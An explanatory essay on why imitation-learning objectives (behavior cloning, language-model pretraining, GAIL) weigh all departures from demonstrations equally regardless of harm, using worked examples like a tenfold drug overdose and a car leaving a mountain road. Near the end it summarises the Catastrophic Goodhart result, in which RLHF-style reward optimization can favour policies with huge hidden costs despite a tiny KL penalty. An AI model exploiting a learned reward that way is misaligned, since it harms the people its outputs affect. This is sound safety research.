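# Why objectives that match human behavior ignore which mistakes matter most

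## Imitation objectives and the cost of a mistake

Imitation learning methods train a machine learning model to do a task from recorded examples of someone doing it. A robot arm learns to stack cubes from recordings of a person steering it, and a language model learns to write from text that people wrote. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) traces the approach back to the late 1980s and to early self-driving systems that mapped visual input straight to control commands.

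The main alternative is to write a mathematical function that scores everything the machine might do, then search for behavior that scores well. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain that engineers often avoid this because good scoring functions are hard to design, optimizing a bad one can produce unwanted behavior that still scores well, and letting a robot learn by trial and error can be expensive or dangerous. It is often easier to show the robot what to do.

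But a designer who doesn't write a scoring function loses the natural place to record that some mistakes are far worse than others. The training objective that replaces it measures how far the model's behavior departs from the demonstrations, but has no term for how serious each departure is.

### Terms

The *demonstrator* is the person or program that supplies the behavior, and the *imitator* is the model that learns to copy it. Most of the literature calls the demonstrator the "expert" and the imitator the "agent" or "learner". A *state* is the situation at a given moment, such as the positions of the arm and the cubes. An *action* is what the demonstrator or imitator does in a state. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each possible action. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task, from start to finish. A set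 of demonstrations is a collection of trajectories or of state-action pairs.

A *divergence* is a number that measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they are identical. Here, the two distributions describe the demonstrator's behavior and the imitator's. A *matching objective* is a training objective that depends only on the divergence between them. *Cost* is the harm that an action or outcome does, measured independently of how often the demonstrator chooses it. A *severe error* is a departure from the demonstrator's behavior that does far more harm than a typical one.

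### Three ways to train an imitator

Behavior cloning treats imitation as a prediction problem. In the procedure Gammelli and colleagues describe, an engineer collects demonstrations, chooses a type of model and a loss that measures the gap between predicted and demonstrated actions, and adjusts the model to minimize that loss over the dataset. Mean squared error, a common choice, grows with the size of a deviation but not with its consequences. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, give the example of a robot stacking cubes. Standard behavior cloning gives the same weight to the robot's reach toward a cube and to the alignment of its gripper, even though a small error during alignment can prevent a stable grasp and an error of similar size during the reach is often recoverable.

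Language model pretraining applies the same idea to text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark), given the text so far. Pretraining adjusts the model so that the tokens people actually wrote receive high probability. In the lecture slides *Foundations of machine learning*, Kasy (2027) describes the model as a policy, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Kasy's running example, the open model Olmo 3, has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and its main pretraining stage used 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, code and papers. The demonstrators are all the people who wrote that text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) explain in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that next-token prediction is a special case of behavior cloning.

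*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduces GAIL, a method for a learner that has only sample trajectories, cannot ask the demonstrator for more, and receives no reward signal. The imitator acts in the environment, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to classify state-action pairs as the demonstrator's or the imitator's. The imitator's policy then shifts toward pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's, and the two networks keep training against each other. This process brings the imitator's *occupancy measure*, which is how often its policy visits each state-action pair, closer to the demonstrator's. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the goal as minimizing the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two measures, with a bonus for randomness in the policy. Ho and Ermon use the word "cost" for a learned function that is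 low for the demonstrator's behavior and high for other behavior. This function measures resemblance to the demonstrator, and nobody gives it information about harm.

### Two imitators and a prescription

Suppose a doctor always writes "10 mg daily" for a certain drug. Two models trained on the doctor's records both write "10 mg daily" 99% of the time. In the remaining 1%, model A writes "10 mg each day", which means the same thing, while model B writes "100 mg daily", which is a tenfold overdose.

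The standard way to score them is the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence, or forward KL. For each thing the demonstrator might do, it takes the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability divided by the imitator's, and it averages the result over what the demonstrator does. Treat each full text as one outcome. The doctor has only one outcome, with probability 1, and both imitators give it probability 0.99. For both, then,

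forward KL = 1 × ln(1 / 0.99) = 0.01005 nats,

where a nat is the unit that comes from using natural logarithms.

If we assign a cost of 0 to the harmless rewording and 1,000 to the overdose, we can compute each imitator's expected cost, which is the sum of each outcome's probability times its cost. Per prescription, this is 0.01 × 0 = 0 for A and 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for B. Over 10,000 prescriptions, each imitator departs from the doctor about 100 times. All of A's patients get the right dose, while about 100 of B's get ten times the right dose.

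The severity of a mistake does not affect forward KL here because forward KL depends only on the probability each imitator gives to the doctor's own text. Where the other 1% goes makes no difference. Scoring the text token by token does not help either, because the log probabilities of the tokens add up to the log probability of the whole text. A's loss of 0.01005 nats occurs at the word "daily", and B's equal loss occurs at the number.

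Forward KL can produce a worse result than a tie between A and B. Imitator C writes "10 mg each day" 20% of the time and otherwise copies the doctor exactly. It never harms anyone, but its forward KL is ln(1 / 0.8), or 0.223 nats, about 22 times that of B.

| Imitator | Departure from the doctor | Forward KL (nats) | Expected cost per prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "10 mg each day", 1% of the time | 0.01005 | 0 |
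| B | "100 mg daily", 1% of the time | 0.01005 | 10 |
| C | "10 mg each day", 20% of the time | 0.223 | 0 |

Training that minimizes forward KL favors B over C. Any patient would choose C.

The costs in this example are invented, but people who build language models have described the same problem. The OpenAI paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) notes that maximum likelihood training, which minimizes forward KL, makes no distinction between important errors, such as making up a fact, and unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym.

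### The error that remains after training

The costs of different mistakes don't matter if the imitator copies the expert perfectly. An imitator that always writes "10 mg daily", as the doctor does, is exactly as safe as the doctor. Ho and Ermon use the identity that a policy's expected cost is the occupancy of each state-action pair times that pair's cost, summed over all pairs. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected cost under any cost function, even if nobody has worked out what the costs are.

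That advantage makes ignoring how serious each mistake is less reckless than it first looks. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes the appeal of a "copycat" AI that "never does anything you wouldn't do". Such a system would not plan to take over the world unless its user would.

An imperfect copy comes with a weaker guarantee. For any measure of quality that runs from 0 to 1, Rohatgi and colleagues find that the imitator's expected quality falls short of the demonstrator's by no more than the Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions. With enough data, this distance shrinks toward zero, provided that some model in the class being trained can represent the demonstrator exactly. The permitted shortfall grows with the quality scale, so if a single outcome can lower quality by 1,000 instead of 1, the permitted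 shortfall is a thousand times larger.

So the missing costs matter only through the *residual error*, meaning the departures from the demonstrator that are still there when training ends. These have several sources:

- **Finite data.** Ho and Ermon point out that in a large environment a finite sample of demonstrations leaves most state-action pairs with no examples at all. A doctor's records might contain two prescriptions for a rare drug.
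- **Limited capacity.** Sometimes no model in the class can represent the demonstrator exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues mention models that try to capture all the text on the internet, and small models that learn from stronger ones.
- **Missing information.** The demonstrator may have acted on something that the imitator cannot observe. If the doctor halves the dose after reading a kidney test, and the records omit the test, the imitator can at best learn how often each dose occurs.
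- **Unfinished training.** The optimization may stop before it reaches the best model available.

More records would help with the rare drug. They would do nothing about the kidney test.

When some error is unavoidable, the objective still determines which error the imitator makes, regardless of harm. In an example from Christiano's essay, a person stacks blocks successfully in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and topples the pile in the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can topple them in a way nearly indistinguishable from the person's. By many natural definitions, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, because toppling the blocks is the only part of the person's behavior it can closely match.

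Christiano's conclusion holds under *reverse KL*, which averages over the imitator's behavior rather than the demonstrator's. Constant failure then scores ln(1 / 0.05), or about 3 nats, while any chance of a slow success makes the divergence infinite, since the person never stacks slowly. Forward KL gives no ranking, because the robot can never produce the quick stack and the divergence is therefore infinite whatever it does. The example is also extreme because the robot and the person have no successful behavior in common. Most imitators can reproduce most of what the demonstrator does well, so the problem is limited to the behavior they can't reproduce.

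### Errors that come from the demonstrator

Now suppose the doctor mistakenly writes "100 mg daily" once in every 1,000 prescriptions. A perfect imitator makes the same mistake at the same rate. Its divergence from the doctor is zero, but at a cost of 1,000 per mistake, its expected cost is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 per prescription. This *inherited error* is a separate problem from residual error.

Matching objectives penalize an imitator for removing the doctor's occasional mistake. An imitator that always wrote "10 mg daily" would be safer than this doctor, but its forward KL would be infinite because it gives zero probability to something the doctor sometimes writes. Stiennon and colleagues list this as a separate fault of likelihood training, which gives models an incentive to put probability on all human demonstrations, including the poor ones. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis also warn that flawed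 demonstrators can lead an imitator to repeat bad behavior, particularly in edge cases.

More data and a larger model tend to reduce residual error, which comes from imperfect copying, but they also make the imitator reproduce the doctor's overdoses more faithfully. Removing those overdoses takes better demonstrators, cleaner records or some signal from outside the demonstrations. An evaluator cannot tell the two kinds of error apart from the imitator's output alone, because a tenfold dose looks the same in both cases. The evaluator also needs to know how often the doctor wrote that dose. If the doctor's expected cost is 1 and the imitator's is 11, then 1 is inherited and the other 10 comes from imperfect copying.

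### Assistants that are only partly imitators

The language models that most people use are trained further after imitation. Anthropic says in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" followed pretraining, to make the model an assistant that behaves according to a written set of values. Lambert (2026), in the talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, names three methods that make up this later training: supervised fine-tuning, training on human or other preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

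Supervised fine-tuning is still imitation. As Kasy's slides explain, it uses the same loss as pretraining, applied to demonstrations of good responses. The other two methods score the model's own outputs, so they can in principle penalize an overdose more heavily than a rewording. They typically also keep the model close to a reference model, so some of what it learned by imitation can remain.

Claims about pure imitation therefore apply only partly to a current assistant. They cover its pretraining, its supervised fine-tuning, and whatever the later stages leave unchanged. They apply fully to a robot trained only by behavior cloning, which is the starting point for Ciftci and colleagues.

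## What behavior cloning, language model pretraining and GAIL penalize

For a robot trained only by behavior cloning, a single loss function defines what counts as a mistake. Language model pretraining applies the same loss to text, while GAIL measures the gap between imitator and demonstrator differently. All three objectives ignore harm, but they penalize some departures from the demonstrated behavior more than others.

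### Behavior cloning

When a robot chooses from a list of actions, such as braking or accelerating, engineers usually train it with log loss. Let p(a|s) be the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and q(a|s) the imitator's probability. The log loss on one demonstrated action is −ln q(a|s). The loss is 0 if the imitator gave that action a probability of 100%, about 0.69 for 50%, and about 4.6 for 1%.

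Training minimizes the average of this loss over the demonstrations. Adding and subtracting ln p(a|s) splits the average into two parts:

average of −ln q(a|s) = average of ln [p(a|s) / q(a|s)] + average of −ln p(a|s)

The first part is the forward KL between the two policies, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The second is the demonstrator's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the demonstrator is. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) points out that the imitator can't change this entropy. Minimizing log loss is therefore the same as minimizing forward KL. For example, a doctor who writes "10 mg" 90% of the time and "20 mg" 10% of the time has an entropy of 0.325 nats. No imitator of this doctor can get its average log loss below 0.325 nats, and any excess is forward KL.

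Many robots output a number instead, such as a steering angle, and engineers train them with mean squared error. This is log loss again, with a restriction on the imitator. Suppose its policy is always a Gaussian (a bell curve) with a fixed width σ, centered on a predicted action m(s). Then

−ln q(a|s) = (a − m(s))² / (2σ²) + a constant

and minimizing log loss means minimizing squared error. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) uses the same identity to turn maximum likelihood for a physical system into a regression problem.

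The restriction to bell curves can be dangerous. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, describe a racing driver who sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. If the left path is −1, the right path is +1, and the driver uses them equally often, a prediction m has an average squared error of ½(m + 1)² + ½(m − 1)², which simplifies to m² + 1. The minimum is at m = 0, which steers the car straight into the obstacle. The calculation doesn't include the obstacle, so it would give the same result on an open road.

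### Language model pretraining

Because the log probabilities of the tokens add up to the log probability of the whole text, the forward KL between whole texts is also a sum:

KL(whole text) = sum over positions t of the average of KL(demonstrator's next token ‖ imitator's next token)

The average at each position is over the beginnings of texts that the demonstrator wrote. This decomposition is the chain rule for KL. Ke and colleagues use the same step for robots, where each trajectory's probability also includes the environment's transition probabilities, which cancel because they are the same for both policies.

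If the doctor always writes "10 mg daily", and an imitator gives "10" a probability of 0.99, then "mg" 0.999, then "daily" 0.98, the three terms are 0.0101, 0.0010 and 0.0202 nats. Their sum, 0.0313, is −ln of the probability the imitator gives the whole prescription.

Each position has the same weight in the sum, whether the token there is a dose or a comma. The sum also leaves out anything the imitator does after a beginning that the demonstrator never wrote. Suppose the imitator writes "100 mg", which this doctor never wrote. It might then add "unusual dose, please check" or just "daily", but neither continuation affects the loss, because the objective has no term for what comes after "100 mg".

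### GAIL

Ho and Ermon derive GAIL from inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding a cost function that assigns a lower cost to the demonstrator's policy than to any other. Reinforcement learning can then find a policy that minimizes this cost.

Because a flexible cost function can easily overfit a finite set of demonstrations, Ho and Ermon subtract a *regularizer* ψ(c), a number that is large for cost functions the designer wants to discourage. Let ρ_π and ρ_E be the occupancy measures of the imitator and the demonstrator, each scaled to sum to 1, and let H(π) be the bonus for randomness in the policy. An expected cost is a sum of occupancy times cost, so the search for a cost function becomes

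maximize over c: [ minimum over π of Σ ρ_π c − H(π) ] − Σ ρ_E c − ψ(c)

where each sum runs over all state-action pairs. Ho and Ermon prove that the maximum and the minimum can change places without changing the resulting policy. This gives a problem stated directly in terms of the imitator:

minimize over π: −H(π) + maximum over c of [ Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) c − ψ(c) ]

The inner maximum measures the gap between the two occupancy measures. It is the largest value, over all cost functions, of the imitator's expected cost minus the demonstrator's, minus ψ. If ψ is constant, any mismatch can be multiplied by an arbitrarily large cost, so the gap is infinite unless the two measures match exactly. Ho and Ermon reject this version as impractical because the imitator could never visit a state-action pair missing from a finite sample of demonstrations.

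GAIL instead allows only negative cost functions, with

ψ(c) = Σ ρ_E [ −c − ln(1 − e^c) ]

Now write D for e^c, which lies between 0 and 1. The terms −ρ_E c and +ρ_E c cancel, leaving

maximum over D of Σ [ ρ_π ln D + ρ_E ln(1 − D) ]

This is the discriminator's task. D is its estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the imitator, and the expression is the negative of its log loss. Setting the derivative to zero for each pair gives the best possible estimate, D = ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_E). Putting this back into the sum gives 2 × JS − ln 4, where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

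JS = ½ KL(ρ_π ‖ m) + ½ KL(ρ_E ‖ m), with m halfway between ρ_π and ρ_E

*f-GAIL* (2020) also notes the constant shift of ln 4, which doesn't affect training. Ho and Ermon define the divergence without the factors of ½, so their values are twice those given here.

The derivation also gives a formula for the "cost" that GAIL learns. Since c = ln D, the ideal cost of a state-action pair is ln [ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_E)], which depends only on how often each policy visits the pair. The cost is −0.69 if both policies visit the pair equally often, and rises to its upper limit of 0 if only the imitator visits it. If the imitator sometimes writes "10 mg each day" and sometimes "100 mg daily", and the doctor writes neither, both phrases get a cost of 0.

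Ghasemipour and colleagues explain that behavior cloning compares actions only in states the demonstrator visited, while GAIL also compares which states the learner and the demonstrator visit. In their experiments on simulated control tasks, matching the visited states contributed most to the better performance of GAIL-type methods. GAIL therefore penalizes a driving policy for the time the car spends on the verge, as well as for the steering that took it there.

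### Why relabeling outcomes changes nothing

Forward KL and Jensen-Shannon both belong to a family called *f-divergences*. Let p(x) and q(x) be the demonstrator's and imitator's probabilities for outcome x, which may be an action, a text or a state-action pair. An f-divergence has the form

D_f(p ‖ q) = Σ q(x) f( p(x) / q(x) )

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u ln u gives forward KL, and f(u) = −ln u gives reverse KL. Choosing f(u) = ½|u − 1| gives total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.

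If each outcome gets a new label, one to one, and keeps its two probabilities, the sum has the same terms in a different order, so its value does not change. For continuous outcomes such as steering angles, relabeling can stretch or squeeze the scale, but this changes both densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. *Transport f-Divergences* (Li, 2025) lists this invariance among the standard properties of f-divergences.

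If the demonstrator never crashes and never takes a particular harmless detour, an imitator that crashes 1% of the time gets the same divergence as one that instead takes the detour 1% of the time, though the expected harm may be far greater. This is because swapping the two outcomes in both distributions doesn't change the divergence between them. The swap turns one imitator into the other but leaves the demonstrator's distribution as it was, since both outcomes have probability zero. The same argument works for any two outcomes that the demonstrator produces equally often.

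*Csiszár indices and interpolating copulas* (2026) proves a stronger version. Merging outcomes also leaves an f-divergence unchanged, provided that they all have the same ratio of the demonstrator's probability to the imitator's. That ratio is zero for everything the doctor never writes, so we can put the harmless rewording and the tenfold overdose into one category without changing the divergence.

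Choosing a different f does not help. *f-GAIL* learns f from the demonstrations and reports better policies than with any fixed choice, but every function it can learn still gives an f-divergence. According to *Cramer-Rao Lower Bound and Information Geometry* (2013), f-divergences are the only divergences with this invariance, apart from simple transformations of them such as their squares. An objective that penalizes a crash and an equally rare detour differently must therefore use something other than an f-divergence, or add something to one.

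This proof shows that the objectives don't depend on how actions and text are labeled, but what a trained network learns can. Networks generalize between inputs that look alike, so the way an engineer encodes actions and text affects which errors remain after training. But options with similar encodings can differ greatly in the harm they cause, as with doses of "10 mg" and "100 mg", which differ by one character.

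### The penalty for something the demonstrator never does

Suppose an imitator copies the demonstrator perfectly, except that with probability ε it does something the demonstrator never does. Each demonstrated outcome then has 1 − ε times its probability under the demonstrator. The divergences follow from their definitions, and the last column applies them to imitators A and B from the prescription example.

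| Divergence | Penalty for probability ε | A (rewording) and B (overdose), each at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −ln(1 − ε), or about ε | 0.01005 |
| Jensen-Shannon | about 0.35ε | 0.0035 |
| Total variation | ε | 0.01 |
| Reverse KL | infinite | infinite |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences from the doctor and the imitator to their midpoint distribution. With ε = 0.01, the midpoint gives the new outcome a probability of 0.005. The KL from the doctor to the midpoint is −ln 0.995, or 0.00501. The KL from the imitator to the midpoint is 0.01 ln 2 + 0.99 ln(0.99 / 0.995), or 0.00194. Their average is 0.0035. For small ε, the divergence is approximately (½ ln 2)ε, or about 0.35ε.

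*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) gives the general rule behind the table. Where one distribution is zero, the contribution to an f-divergence is the other distribution's probability times a constant that depends on f, not on the outcome, and may be infinite. Under forward KL, the constant for an undemonstrated outcome is zero, so the whole penalty of −ln(1 − ε) comes from the probability the imitator took from demonstrated outcomes. Ke and colleagues therefore say that forward KL has "no explicit penalty for generating outlier samples".

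Reverse KL seems safer because it gives an infinite penalty to any policy that takes actions the demonstrator never takes, and Ke and colleagues recommend it for demonstrators who solve a task in several ways. In their test with three actions, the demonstrator picks a and b equally often and never picks c. The imitator can learn one of three policies: always a, always b, or a mixture that sometimes picks c. Minimizing reverse KL yields "always a", while minimizing forward KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence yields the mixture.

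Under forward KL, "always a" has an infinite penalty because it never produces b. The mixture has a lower penalty even if it picks c 98% of the time: −ln 0.02, or 3.9 nats. Under Jensen-Shannon, the penalty for "always a" is 0.216, and the mixture's is lower as long as it picks c less than half the time. If c means driving into a tree, both objectives favor a terrible policy. If c is a third safe route, the mixture is fine and reverse KL rules it out for no good reason.

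In Ke and colleagues' example, reverse KL is safer because staying close to what the demonstrator does happens to be safe. It still gives the harmless rewording and the overdose the same infinite penalty. In practice, nobody can compute that penalty from a finite sample, since an act missing from the sample might be one the demonstrator sometimes does. In larger tasks involving simulated robot control, Ke and colleagues had to mix some of the task's true reward into training to get reliable results, so those runs do not show what reverse KL does by itself.

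### How penalties differ between departures

Matching objectives penalize some departures more than others. Under log loss, the penalty depends on how often the demonstrator takes an action and on the ratio between the demonstrator's and imitator's probabilities of taking it. Suppose a driver brakes hard in one state out of every 10,000, always to avoid a collision. One imitator copies the driver perfectly elsewhere but brakes in only half of these emergencies. Its forward KL is 0.0001 × ln 2, or 0.00007 nats per state. A second imitator always brakes when it should, but in ordinary states it varies its steering harmlessly 1% of the time. Its forward KL is 0.01005 nats per state, about 145 times as large.

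Log loss strongly penalizes an imitator for completely omitting a safety action that appears in the demonstrations. If the first imitator's probability of braking in an emergency falls from one half to one in a million, its penalty in those states rises from 0.69 to 13.8 nats, and it keeps rising as the probability approaches zero. There is no comparable penalty for adding a dangerous action that the demonstrations don't contain.

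Frequency can also carry some information about harm, because careful people do harmful things less often than harmless ones. Suppose the doctor writes "10 mg each day" in 0.5% of prescriptions and "100 mg daily" in one in a million. An imitator that writes the rewording 1% of the time, but otherwise matches the doctor, has a reverse KL of 0.0019. One that instead writes the overdose 1% of the time has a reverse KL of 0.082, more than 40 times as much. The forward KL is 0.0015 for the rewording and 0.0100 for the overdose.

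So a matching objective can rank a rare, harmful act below a common, harmless one, but only because the harmful act is rarer. If the doctor writes the harmless phrase "ten milligrams, once every day" in one out of a million prescriptions, an imitator that writes it 1% of the time gets the same reverse KL of 0.082 as the one that writes the overdose.

GAIL's penalty also depends on how long a departure from the demonstrations lasts, because occupancy is a share of time. A car that drives on an empty verge for 100 time steps spends about 100 times as long outside demonstrated behavior as a car that hits a cyclist in one time step and then returns to the demonstrator's path. When both shares of time are small, the first car's Jensen-Shannon penalty is also about 100 times as large.

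### When the penalty depends on distance

Squared error is a form of log loss that depends on distance because it restricts predictions to bell curves of fixed width. Such a curve gives less probability to actions farther from its center. After a relabeling that scrambles the scale, it is generally no longer a bell curve, so the dependence on distance doesn't contradict the relabeling argument.

*Wasserstein distance* accounts for how far apart outcomes are. If two probability distributions are pictured as piles of earth, it is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. Li explains that the result depends on a "ground cost" between outcomes, which someone has to choose.

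Imitation learning can use the Wasserstein distance in place of Jensen-Shannon. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier method that does this, InfoGAIL, and shows how it fits Ho and Ermon's framework. If the regularizer ψ allows only cost functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance between state-action pairs, the gap between occupancy measures becomes the Wasserstein distance. If ψ allows any cost function with values between −1 and 1, the gap becomes twice the total variation. Narrowing the allowed cost functions further is one way to bring in knowledge about which mistakes cause harm.

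But ordinary distance is a poor measure of harm. Suppose a driver on a mountain road always stays in the center of the lane, with a sheer drop starting 0.5 meters to the right and an empty lay-by extending 3 meters to the left. Two imitators each stray from the driver's position 1% of the time, one by 0.6 meters to the right and the other by 2.5 meters to the left.

| Imitator | Forward KL (nats) | Mean squared error (m²) | Wasserstein distance (m) | Result of the departure |
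|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m right | 0.01005 | 0.0036 | 0.006 | Falls off the road |
| 2.5 m left | 0.01005 | 0.0625 | 0.025 | Enters an empty lay-by |

Forward KL scores the two imitators equally. Squared error and Wasserstein distance favor the one that goes over the edge, by factors of about 17 and 4 respectively. Both measures increase smoothly with distance in either direction, so they don't capture the abrupt rise in harm at the drop.

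Even a measure that uses distances can miss a dangerous departure entirely. Li proposes a hybrid of Wasserstein distance and f-divergences for outcomes on a line that is zero whenever one distribution is a shifted copy of the other. If the driver's position varied slightly around the center of the lane, an imitator with the same variation around a point 0.6 meters to the right would get a perfect score.

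A Wasserstein objective would rank the two imitators correctly if its ground cost assigned a small distance to the half meter before the drop and a very large one to the next few centimeters. An engineer could choose such a ground cost only by already knowing where the drop is and how bad going over it would be. The driver's recorded positions are all in the center of the lane, so they don't provide this information.

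## How much harm a small divergence allows

Because a matching objective doesn't account for how severe mistakes are, a designer might try to make the divergence so small that severity stops mattering. Whether this works depends on how harmful a mistake can be and on whether one mistake leads to others.

### One decision with a maximum cost

Let the cost c(x) of each outcome x lie between 0 and a maximum C. With p for the demonstrator's probabilities and q for the imitator's, as before, the imitator's excess expected cost is

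Σ q(x) c(x) − Σ p(x) c(x) = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] c(x)

Only outcomes that the imitator produces more often than the demonstrator can add to this sum. Their surplus probabilities add up to the total variation, and each surplus gets multiplied by at most C. Therefore

excess expected cost ≤ C × total variation

Imitator B writes the overdose 1% of the time, so its bound is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, which is exactly its true excess. Imitator A, which writes the harmless rewording instead, has the same bound but an excess of zero.

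Training usually minimizes forward KL, so the bound needs a link between forward KL and total variation. *Pinsker's inequality* provides one:

total variation ≤ √(KL / 2)

To prove it, sort all outcomes into two categories: those the demonstrator produces more often than the imitator, and the rest. Let a and b be the demonstrator's and imitator's probabilities for the first category, so that the total variation is a − b. Merging outcomes never increases KL, so it is enough to show that

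g(b) = a ln(a / b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a) / (1 − b)] − 2(a − b)²

is never negative. The slope of g is (b − a) × [1 / (b(1 − b)) − 4]. Since b(1 − b) is at most ¼, the square bracket is never negative. So g falls until b reaches a and rises afterward, and its lowest value is g(a) = 0.

Combining the two inequalities gives

excess expected cost ≤ C × √(KL / 2)

For the prescription example, Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 1,000 × √(0.01005 / 2), or about 71, while B's true excess is 10. The bound is loose here because it must also hold for demonstrators whose behavior varies. Suppose a trader loses 1,000 on half of all trades and breaks even on the rest, and an imitator loses 1,000 on 57.05% of trades. The forward KL is again 0.01005, but the excess is 70.5, almost the most that the bound allows.

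The bound is tighter when the demonstrator always does the same thing. Forward KL then equals −ln(1 − total variation), which is at least as large as the total variation, so the excess is at most C × KL. For the doctor, this bound is 10.05.

Total variation stays the same when p and q are swapped, so Pinsker's inequality holds for reverse KL too. In both directions, the guarantee weakens quickly as the worst outcome gets worse. To keep the excess below 1 for every possible demonstrator, a designer relying on Pinsker's inequality needs a divergence below 2 / C², where C is the harm from the worst outcome. This limit is 0.000002 nats if C is 1,000, and two trillionths of a nat if C is a million.

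### Forward KL without a maximum cost

If harm has no maximum, a small forward KL does not limit expected harm. Suppose an imitator copies the demonstrator with probability 1 − e and otherwise does something whose harm exceeds 1/e. Its forward KL is at most −ln(1 − e), which approaches zero as e does. But the harmful act alone adds more than e × 1/e = 1 to expected harm, however small e is.

The table starts with the overdose and moves to rarer and worse acts, each costing 10/e.

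| Probability e | Cost of the act | Forward KL (nats) | Contribution to expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.01005 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.0001 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.000001 | 10 |

If the harm grew like 1/e² instead, the expected harm would rise without limit as the divergence went to zero. All of this holds however careful the demonstrator is.

Any particular act does a finite amount of harm, so a designer who knew the worst possible harm could go back to the capped bound. This fails in practice when nobody knows that figure, or when it is so large that no achievable divergence makes the bound useful.

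### Reverse KL and light-tailed costs

Reverse KL gives more protection because it charges the imitator for doing things that the demonstrator does rarely. The *Donsker-Varadhan inequality* makes this precise. For any number λ greater than 0,

imitator's expected cost ≤ [ reverse KL + ln(average of e^(λc)) ] / λ

where the average is over the demonstrator's outcomes.

The proof takes a few lines. Let Z be the average of e^(λc), and define a new distribution r(x) = p(x) e^(λc(x)) / Z, which is the demonstrator's distribution tilted toward costly outcomes. Writing out the divergence from q to r gives

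KL(q ‖ r) = KL(q ‖ p) − λ × (imitator's expected cost) + ln Z

A KL divergence is never negative, and rearranging gives the inequality.

The bound is useful only if Z is finite for some λ, which means that costs under the demonstrator are *light-tailed*. The probability of a cost above t must fall at least exponentially fast as t grows, but costs need not have a maximum.

If the demonstrator's costs follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best choice of λ gives an upper bound on the excess of σ × √(2 × reverse KL). For example, if the costs average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, an imitator with a reverse KL of 0.01005 has an expected cost of at most 52.8. Roughly the same bound holds for other light-tailed costs when the divergence is small, so the excess shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

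Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a similar theorem, also by tilting the distribution exponentially. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to score well on a learned reward while a penalty on reverse KL keeps it close to a base model. The base model takes the demonstrator's place and the tail is in the reward instead of the cost, but the mathematics is the same for any number assigned to an outcome.

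### Heavy-tailed costs

The protection disappears if costs are *heavy-tailed*, meaning the probability of a cost above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed demonstrator distribution with a finite average, there is another distribution with an average as high as you like and a reverse KL as close to zero as you like.

Their construction picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of everything above it to k/t, for some constant k. It scales all outcomes above the threshold up by one factor and all outcomes below it down by another. Outcomes above t now contribute at least (k/t) × t = k to the average. The reverse KL is at most about

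(k/t) × ln[1 / (demonstrator's probability of exceeding t)]

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the product goes to zero as t rises.

To put numbers on this, suppose the demonstrator's cost exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for every t above 1. The demonstrator's expected cost is 1.5. Using k = 10 gives these imitators:

| Threshold t | Demonstrator's chance of exceeding t | Imitator's chance | Reverse KL (nats) | Imitator's expected cost |
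|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.151 | 16.5 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 16.5 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 16.5 |

Expected cost stays at eleven times the demonstrator's as the divergence falls toward zero. If costs instead followed an exponential distribution with the same average of 1.5, the same change would require a divergence of about 6.6 nats at the first threshold and 6.7 at the others, so a small divergence would rule it out.

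The theorem assumes a heavy tail, which strictly requires costs with no maximum. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that rewards do have a maximum for a model with a finite context window, because it has only finitely many possible inputs. They count a distribution as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well. A maximum cost of 10 million would remove the last row of the table but leave the other two almost unchanged.

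The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Training on a reward favors them because they score well. Pure imitation does not, so an imitator's errors have no particular tendency to be the most harmful ones, although its objective doesn't prevent them from being so.

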